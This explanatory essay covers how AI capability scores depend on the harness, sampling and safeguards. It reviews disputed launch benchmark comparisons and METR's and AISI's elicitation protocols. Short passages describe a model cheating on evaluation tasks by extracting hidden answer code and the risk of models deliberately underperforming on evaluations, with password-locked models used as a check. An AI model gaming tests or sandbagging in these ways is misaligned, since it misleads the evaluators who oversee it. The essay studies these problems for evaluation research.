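# Should AI capability evaluations report default behavior and maximally elicited ceilings as separate records?

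## What a capability score measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as programming problems, exam questions or puzzles, grade the results and publish a score, which is the share of tasks the model completed successfully. Developers report these scores when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and companies and governments use them to judge whether a model has become dangerous.

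A published capability score means little unless the test setup is also stated, because the score depends on both the model and the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of software around it and 98.6% with another. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them, or compares it with a rival model's score from the other setup, can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

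Evaluators disagree about which results to publish. Some would publish the highest score they can reach, others a score from an ordinary setup, and others a curve showing how performance changes with effort. Another proposal is to keep separate records of a model's default performance and its performance after people have worked to raise its score.

### The parts of a tested system

"The model" usually means its weights, the billions of numbers that training fixes. Weights cannot be tested on their own. Someone has to write a prompt, the text that sets out the task, and this is easier to get wrong than it sounds. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of an agent whose code accidentally cut off part of the task instructions. The model may also receive tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a program that runs Python code.

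The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that feeds the model its prompts, passes its commands to the tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and decides when the run stops. An agent's score therefore always reflects both the model and the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", which hands out tasks and grades the results. "Harness" on its own normally means the agent harness.

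The reasoning setting controls how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The token budget limits the total number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can read and write during one attempt. How much the budget matters depends heavily on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved scores on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, with a spread of ±11.0, though they used only twelve problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points.

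Evaluators also decide how many attempts each task gets and, if there are several, which answer counts. Both choices involve enough mathematics to need separate discussion below.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a chosen set of examples, changes the model's weights, so an evaluator who fine-tunes has, strictly speaking, tested a different model from the one on sale. Safeguards usually lower scores, because refusal training and filters stop a model from doing certain tasks and a grader gives a refusal the same zero as a failure. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, found that the errors remaining in version 4.0 were largely refusals and runs that exceeded their output limit. Some evaluators avoid this problem by using a safeguards-off model, a version without the public version's refusals and filters.

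A capability score also depends on the memory and processor limits of the machine used for the evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs of one Claude model, with one harness, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which only these limits changed. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large bundle of data-science packages. This worked under generous limits, but under tight ones the machine ran out of memory before the model had written any of its solution.

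A capability score also depends on chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench Verified, another software test, and found that the score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

### Several attempts at one task

The chance that one attempt succeeds is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

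pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice nobody knows p. Putting an observed success rate into the formula looks harmless but gives a biased estimate, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, pointed out when they introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Their remedy is to draw n samples per task, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

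1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The shortcut gives 67%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the pass@k estimate requires each sample to be an independent draw from the model. Retries in which the model can see its earlier failures break that assumption. Evaluators compute pass@k for each task and then average over tasks, because some tasks are much harder than others. In a small experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and 20.9% of its answers were right. Applying the formula as if that rate held for every question predicts a pass@32 of 99.9%, but the measured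 figure was 77%.

A high pass@k means that the k answers often include a correct one, but somebody still has to find it. Best-of-n produces n answers and submits the one that a selection method ranks highest, so it equals pass@n only if the selection method never misses a correct answer. In the same mathematics experiment, choosing among the 32 answers with a perfect checker gave a score of 77.2%. A checker that looked only at whether the answer had the right format scored 21.3%, hardly better than picking at random. Chen and colleagues had found a similar gap in programming. Their best model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% if they used the problem's own unit tests to choose the answer, and 44.5% if they submitted the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability.

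Checkers between these extremes help up to a point. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts most correct answers and a few wrong ones. The score is close to a perfect checker's when there are few samples, but as samples are added, the wrong answers it accepts limit the score. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found this pattern in practice. The selection methods it tested levelled off by about 100 samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising to nearly 100%.

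Majority voting needs no checker because the evaluator submits whichever answer came up most often. It scored 45.5% in the mathematics experiment. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, extra samples make voting more likely to select it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that voting, unlike pass@k, can get worse as the number of samples grows.

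These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose Model A always solves half the tasks on a test and never solves the rest. Model B solves every task with probability 0.2. With one attempt A scores 50% and B scores 20%. With ten, A still scores 50%, while B reaches 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. B overtakes A at the fourth attempt. The method of picking an answer matters as much as the number of attempts:

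| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 50% | 20% |
| At least one of ten correct (pass@10) | 50% | 89% |
| Best of ten: first answer accepted by a checker that passes 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | 50% | 66% |
| Majority vote of ten, every wrong answer different | 50% | 65% |
| Majority vote of ten, every wrong answer the same | 50% | 2% |
| All ten correct | 50% | practically 0% |

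Anthropic's guide calls the measure in the last row pass^k and recommends it for products whose users expect the same good result every time. Which model is better therefore depends on who is using it. B is better for someone who can easily test every answer, while A is better for someone who has to act on the first one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that the second situation is the usual one, since good checkers exist mainly for code with a test suite, formal proofs and questions with an answer key. However, an attacker trying to break into a computer is in the first situation, because they soon find out whether an attempt worked.

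Real models do cross over like this, though less dramatically. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) followed a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On the training questions, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Training had made the model more dependable on some questions but stopped it from solving others that it had occasionally got right. It is unclear how general this is. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compared models before and after training on 1,060 new competition problems and found a crossover in two pairs with 1.5 billion weights, but none in two pairs with 7 billion.

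### Default behavior, elicited ceiling and elicitation gap

Default behavior is what a model does under a stated ordinary setup, without any effort to raise its test score. Elicitation is work done after training to bring out more of a model's ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists better prompts, outside tools, choosing among several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of models that criticize each other's work. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use much the same categories and add generating extra training data.

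The elicited ceiling is the highest score that evaluators have reached so far through elicitation. The name is a little misleading, because the score is a lower bound on what the model can do under the same rules, and a more skilled team might have reached a higher one.

The elicitation gap is the elicited ceiling minus the default score on the same test. METR wanted to measure this gap so that it could add a safety margin to its measurements, and a companion report from METR (2024) roughly estimated it using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Any such estimate depends on which elicitation methods the evaluators allow. If the default for the Codex model above is one sample, its gap is about 40 points when evaluators can use the unit tests to pick the answer, and about 7 points when they can't.

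The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do is sound, but it does not necessarily match the distinction between ceiling and default scores. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "capability" and the second "propensity". More capability never makes success less likely, whereas a tendency such as risk aversion can be too weak or too strong for a given task. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) therefore model success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with the tendency and one falling, so that the model does well in a middle range. They used prompts to push models from six families towards either extreme of four tendencies, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone.

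A model that fails under ordinary conditions may be unable to do the task, or it may be able to but have a habit that gets in the way, and a default score doesn't distinguish these cases. METR's guidelines try to separate them by asking how easily a failure can be fixed. If an agent submits its work unchecked with most of its token budget unused, the failure is "spurious", and a little fine-tuning or a reminder in the harness should fix it. METR puts ethical refusals in the same class. If an agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure is "real". Other failures involve trade-offs. For example, an agent may reason so carefully that it runs out of budget, and fixing this for one task may hurt its performance on another. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into such groups.

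The ceiling is also an imperfect measure of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts an earlier philosophical account, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Elicitation is a way to get the system to "try", but a model can score high on pass@k without succeeding reliably on each attempt. On one problem that Chen and colleagues printed, the success rate is 0.005 per sample. Five hundred samples would contain a correct program about 92% of the time, and a set of unit tests would find it. On this account, the model alone lacks the capability, but the model combined with the tests and the 500 attempts arguably has it.

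A default and a ceiling also usually differ in more than one way. The default might be a single attempt with a standard harness, a medium reasoning setting and the safeguards on. The ceiling might be ten attempts with custom tools, the maximum reasoning setting and the safeguards off. The difference between the two scores combines the effects of all four changes, and nobody can separate them afterwards because the effects do not simply add. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger token budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the harness gave the model feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and by 8.3 points when it did not.

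The best setup can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since variety helps only if there are many chances to be right. An evaluator who tunes for pass@1 will therefore end up with a different setup and a different ceiling from one who tunes for pass@100. Many results also combine default and raised settings. McFadyen and colleagues used high reasoning settings and very large budgets, but kept one deliberately plain harness for every model. Calling such a run "default" or "ceiling" is unclear unless the report also states which settings the evaluators left alone and which they raised.

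## How different kinds of result came to be compared in one table

When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table of the model's scores beside those of rival models. The company tests its own model but often copies the other scores from leaderboards or rivals' announcements, so scores in the same row may come from different prompts, harnesses and numbers of attempts. In several well-known cases, the new model's lead disappeared once people compared results obtained in the same way.

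### Four disputed comparisons, 2023 to 2025

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) reported that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. The test's makers put expert performance at 89.8%. Google's product page showed the 90.0% next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, with a note underneath that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

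GPT-4 had answered each question after seeing five sample questions with their answers, which is called five-shot prompting. Gemini had written out 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, the evaluators took the majority answer. If not, they fell back on the answer Gemini gave without any written reasoning. The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, gives results for both models under both methods:

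| MMLU score | Five-shot prompting | 32 chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

The Decoder pointed out at the time that Gemini led only with the new method and fell behind with the old one, five-shot prompting. Its five-shot score was also six points below that of the human experts.

The right-hand column compares like with like, and Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model. But the method helped Gemini much more than GPT-4. According to the report's appendix, using the 32 chains without the fallback raised Gemini's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%, and adding the fallback raised it to 90.0%. GPT-4's score rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the chains alone, and the fallback added nothing. The method also wasn't a feature of the product, and Zvi, in *Gemini 1.0*, wondered when users would be able to switch it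 on.

Both the setup and the model changed between OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o3 and the outside test. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's Mark Chen said the score took aggressive use of computing at test time. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI, the institute that runs FrontierMath, published its own results on 18 April 2025. Epoch found that the released o3 scored about 10%. The December figures had included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, so OpenAI had not hidden the weaker result.

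Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

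An older puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1, allows a rough comparison of the two versions. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limit lifted, while the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The comparison is only rough because OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 data in the preview's training. At the high setting, the released model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the foundation kept the figure off its leaderboard because the tasks it answered tended to be easier.

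The 15-point fall on FrontierMath therefore has no single explanation, and the published results don't show how much each change contributed. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI has since corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so neither figure can be compared with current scores.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives the model 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, and labels the result "cons@64", which means a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* also gives the single-attempt scores:

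| AIME 2025 score | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | missing from xAI's chart |

With one attempt each, OpenAI's model beats both of xAI's. If voting is used only for xAI's models, OpenAI's model loses to both. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models. According to the TechCrunch report that Kowatek reposted, Igor Babushkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with each other. xAI's announcement also reports that Grok 3 scored 84.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, without stating whether voting produced that score too.

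The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick concerned which version of the model Meta had submitted to LMArena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In April 2025, after users questioned Maverick's results, LMArena published more than 2,000 of these contests. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it criticized Meta for not making clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch post, which Willison also quoted, had attributed the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models, but that Meta never warned readers that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

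The customized version of Meta's Maverick model wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the released version, which by 11 April ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (AIChief, *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark*, 2025). Meta denied inflating its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

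### The launch tables of September 2026

In the week to 5 September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. All four companies reported a score on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists 75.4% for Muse Spark, 74.1% for Astra, 73.7% for Gemini and 67.4% for Fable. Although listed together, these scores come from separate tests under conditions that the companies only partly disclosed. The 1.3-point gap between the top two is equivalent to only one or two tasks. Vellum, an AI software company, noted that the public leaderboard already had two other models around 74% with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

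Google and Meta disclosed where their rivals' scores came from. According to Google's methodology page, other companies' results are those companies' own figures unless otherwise noted, and the DeepSWE comparisons come from a public leaderboard run by DataCurve. Meta used the same leaderboard for DeepSWE. For other tests, it chose rival scores from its own runs, official leaderboards or the rivals' announcements. Marie had to infer OpenAI's sources from the numbers. OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four scores from Anthropic's table and adds one from Google's.

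Naming the source of a score doesn't show whether the setups matched. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in Anthropic's and Google's tables, but 68.3% in Meta's. The differences are much larger on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, but mixing them can widen that lead or reverse it. Opus 5 leads by 30.7 points if its score comes from Meta and Sol's from Anthropic, and trails by 19.8 points if its score comes from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta. Marie attributes such discrepancies to differences in the version of the test, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring.

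Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score if the source is clear and the setup is the same. This can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. The danger is that a company tunes the setup for its new model, runs it at the highest reasoning setting and compares it with older or lower-effort results for other companies' models. Meta's 75.4% on DeepSWE, for example, came from Muse Spark's maximum reasoning setting. OpenAI's launch page carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so the scores in Astra's column may come from different reasoning settings. Taking the highest of several noisy results also raises a score slightly, even if the settings make no difference.

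Safeguards differed too. According to Vellum, Anthropic disclosed that the older Fable 5 had scored zero on AutomationBench tasks wherever its safeguards intervened. Fable 5.1's improvement from 17.1% to 31.4% may therefore partly reflect fewer interventions rather than greater ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safety settings, scored 60.9%, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1*. Astra's score, about 58%, lies between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the company ran two tests of hacking ability, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, without the public product's safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

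OpenAI changed some of its numbers after publishing them. By comparing archived copies of the page, Forlini found that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Some revisions helped rivals, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. That is plausible for the smaller changes, but readers couldn't check. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told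 Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

A company can assemble a table from several sources without favoring its own model. In August 2026, xAI compared Grok 4.6 with other models on ten benchmarks, using the best score it could find for each rival, either from the rival's own reports or from public results. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* counted seven tests on which a competitor scored highest. Using rivals' best scores is generous to them, but it still puts results from different setups in the same table.

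### Weak tests presented as the limit of AI

Academic papers often make the opposite mistake. Researchers test a cheap or outdated model with a plain prompt, it fails, and they conclude in the paper's summary that "AI" cannot do the task. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common the elements of this mistake are. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records, of which a classifier kept 18,574 that evaluated such models.

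To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they calculated how far the tested model trailed the best publicly available model at the time of the test. The median gap across the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. The same delay produces a larger gap when the best models improve faster, so researchers have not necessarily become slower.

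The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the tests were run, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates for the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. Those papers may not be typical, since researchers who record their dates may also choose their models more carefully, but the smaller figure is still a reason not to rely on the larger one.

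The evidence on missing information is stronger. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts stated whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical study in which GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, does badly at medical diagnosis. The abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper repeats this as a finding about AI.

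They also illustrate how several small handicaps could add up. If nine features of a setup each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, only 39% remains. In practice the effects interact, as they acknowledge, so the 39% is not an estimate. They did not repeat any of the studies with a newer model, so some of the papers that tested old models may have reached conclusions that also hold for the best models.

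### Three kinds of mismatch

The cases fall into three groups, and o3 belongs in two of them:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not disclosed | OpenAI's harness for o3 on FrontierMath; its hallucination test for Astra; most academic papers on reasoning models |
| The conditions were disclosed but unequal | Gemini Ultra against GPT-4; Grok 3 against o3-mini; rivals' scores in Google's and Meta's tables of September 2026 |
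| The tested model differed from the released one | o3 on FrontierMath; Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena; Astra's hacking tests without the public safeguards |

Fuller footnotes would help with the first group but do much less for the second. Google's footnote mentioned the different prompting techniques and xAI labeled its 64 votes, but readers still saw a lead that depended on the difference. They needed the rival's score under the same conditions, which Google had but printed only in its technical report. In the third group, the score would not have applied to the product even if the prompts, harnesses and numbers of attempts had been identical. Published results of that kind have to identify the exact version of the model and state whether the public can use it.

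## The case for reporting the highest score that can be reached

The argument for reporting ceilings comes mainly from safety testing. A company choosing a model wants to know how it will behave in ordinary use, but a safety evaluator wants to know what someone could do with it if they tried hard, including someone with bad intentions and some skill. A low score from a weak setup doesn't measure that, and it can reassure people who ought to be worried.

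*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives two examples. Meta believed its tests had ruled out dangerous hacking abilities in a model, but on one set of tests the score later rose from 5% to 100%. The model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts per task and got about 0.72. The higher figure is arguably closer to real use, since people can often try again or pick the best of several outputs. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts wherever the threat allows them, as in programming.

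Supporters of this view also think that underestimating a model is a more serious mistake than overestimating it. METR (2024) proposed cautious danger thresholds, reasoning that the usual response to an alarm would be to pause and build a better test. A false alarm would then cause some delay, whereas a missed danger could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

### METR's reasons for testing an enhanced model

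In its 2024 guidelines, METR gives three reasons for measuring a model after some enhancement instead of as it stands. One is that somebody may modify the model. Outsiders can fine-tune an openly released or stolen model, and a developer's own employees can fine-tune its models at any time.

The highest score also matters even if the weights are secure, because a popular model will have many users trying different methods, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve.

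METR's remaining reason is that a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. Evaluators who work to raise the score are harder to fool in this way.

The case for reporting a ceiling does not depend on finding the highest score anyone could ever reach. METR wanted to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would bring out, without making evaluators do all that work themselves. The standard in its wider protocol is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. METR thought a small team could run the whole evaluation in about a month for a few million dollars.

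### The 2024 guidelines, step by step

Evaluators start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and they give it a harness. At a minimum, the harness must let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long to fit in its context window. If they have several versions of the model or harness, they use the one that performs best.

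They then run the model on a development set, which contains tasks separate from those used for the final score. They look for the main causes of failure, fix what they can and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures, meaning the easily fixable ones, and every other major type. If new types keep appearing, they can also stop after tackling the five most important causes.

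After that they run the test set and sort whatever failures remain. A bad habit counts as spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to recognize it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. The three kinds of failure get different treatment:

| Kind of failure | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Fix all of them | Fix and rerun, correct the agent and let it continue, or count the run as a success |
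| Tradeoff: a fix here may do harm on other tasks | Improve the model or harness, or decide to correct each case by hand | Correct by hand if that was the decision; otherwise leave the failure |
| Real: no obvious fix | Make a good-faith effort to fix | Normally leave the failure |

Suppose the task is to repair a web server that won't start. The agent reads the logs and finds the faulty setting, but writes instructions for a human to correct it and submits with most of its token budget unused. The automatic score is zero. METR lists this kind of failure as spurious, so the evaluators tell the agent to do the job itself and let it continue from there.

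The agent now rewrites the whole configuration file in one go without testing it, and the server still doesn't start. METR classes this as a tradeoff. If the evaluators decided during development to correct the habit by hand, they step in again. If they tried to train it away and the training didn't carry over to this task, the run counts as a failure. Suppose they step in, and the agent tests its changes this time but misunderstands how two programs share a network port. That is a real failure, so the score stays at zero. If the server had started after the first correction, the run would have counted as a success.

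If the evaluators in this example had counted the run as a success after finding the first, spurious failure, they would have credited the agent with a repair it couldn't make. METR acknowledges that its procedure overestimates a model's abilities when evaluators wrongly call a failure spurious. The procedure can also underestimate them if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure.

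Several checks guard against other errors. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have tuned their setup too closely to the development tasks. Evaluators may not exclude or repeat runs to lower the total score, and they need specific evidence that a success was memorized before they discard it. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which acts less capable unless it is given a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the model should score as well without the password as with it.

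Finally, the evaluators write a report that explains why any test run fell short of a perfect score and lists any warning signs. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later gains. They don't have to rule out the possibility that one of a hundred untried methods would work. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score, which would show whether the declaration was justified.

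When METR published these informed guesses, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by the method.

### METR's practice in 2026

METR still works in roughly this order. Its main measure is now the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness and fix spurious failures on a small development set. They then run every task in a larger test set six times, about 1,000 runs in all, and check for cheating and for token budgets that were too small. The process takes at least one to two weeks. This is lighter elicitation than the guidelines called for, because it centers on the harness rather than fine-tuning.

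METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested some readers' suspicion that METR's plain, general-purpose harnesses were holding models back. It compared them with the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's harness 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, which is about even. OpenAI's Codex beat it only 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget to 32 million barely changed the result. An elaborate commercial harness therefore added little for these two models, but that won't hold everywhere, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

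In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version supplied by OpenAI, and ran into a different difficulty. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
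|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. A policy of publishing the highest score would select the last one, so it needs a rule about what counts as success. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. Its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also relied on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation. Outsiders therefore still depend on developers for part of the case that a ceiling is high enough.

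METR still evaluates individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now also asks for evidence about a developer's internal use of AI, such as whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also worries about underestimating models. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months turning the institute's varied practices into a common protocol, written as a checklist. AISI researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the data they use for tuning. They record failed methods as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The checklist also covers elicitation work such as writing prompts, building harnesses and fixing egregious failures.

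AISI adds that evaluators can match a setup to a particular kind of attacker, since attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. An expert with a laboratory might gain a great deal from a hundred attempts, while a novice who can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one gains little. The same model therefore has a different ceiling for each kind of attacker, and a single highest score is hard to interpret unless evaluators state which kind it applies to.

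Companies don't always link their elicitation methods to the efforts that attackers might make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% on this criterion. The framework listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but did not make that link.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which draws on AISI's protocol. It recommends that evaluators divide the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for free exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning their setup, and the other 20–30% for the final score. It also recommends that they record each change, their reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they rejected.

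The network, however, defines the aim of elicitation as bringing out ability at whatever level is relevant to the evaluation, which need not be the ceiling. It considers elicitation important even for tests of typical performance. Supporters of reporting ceilings can cite the guidance for its methods, but not for the view that evaluators should always publish the maximum.

### Where the five- to twentyfold figure comes from

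AISI supports its case with the claim that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The figure goes back to the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, who wanted a common unit for gains on very different tests. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score after an enhancement. Then estimate C′, the compute that would have produced the same score without the enhancement. The "compute-equivalent gain" is

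C′ / C

For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They could often calculate only a lower bound, and said that they lacked confidence in each individual estimate. Most of the enhancements they examined had a gain above 5 and some had one above 20, so "five to twenty" simplifies a very uneven set of results. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on tests of that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language tests.

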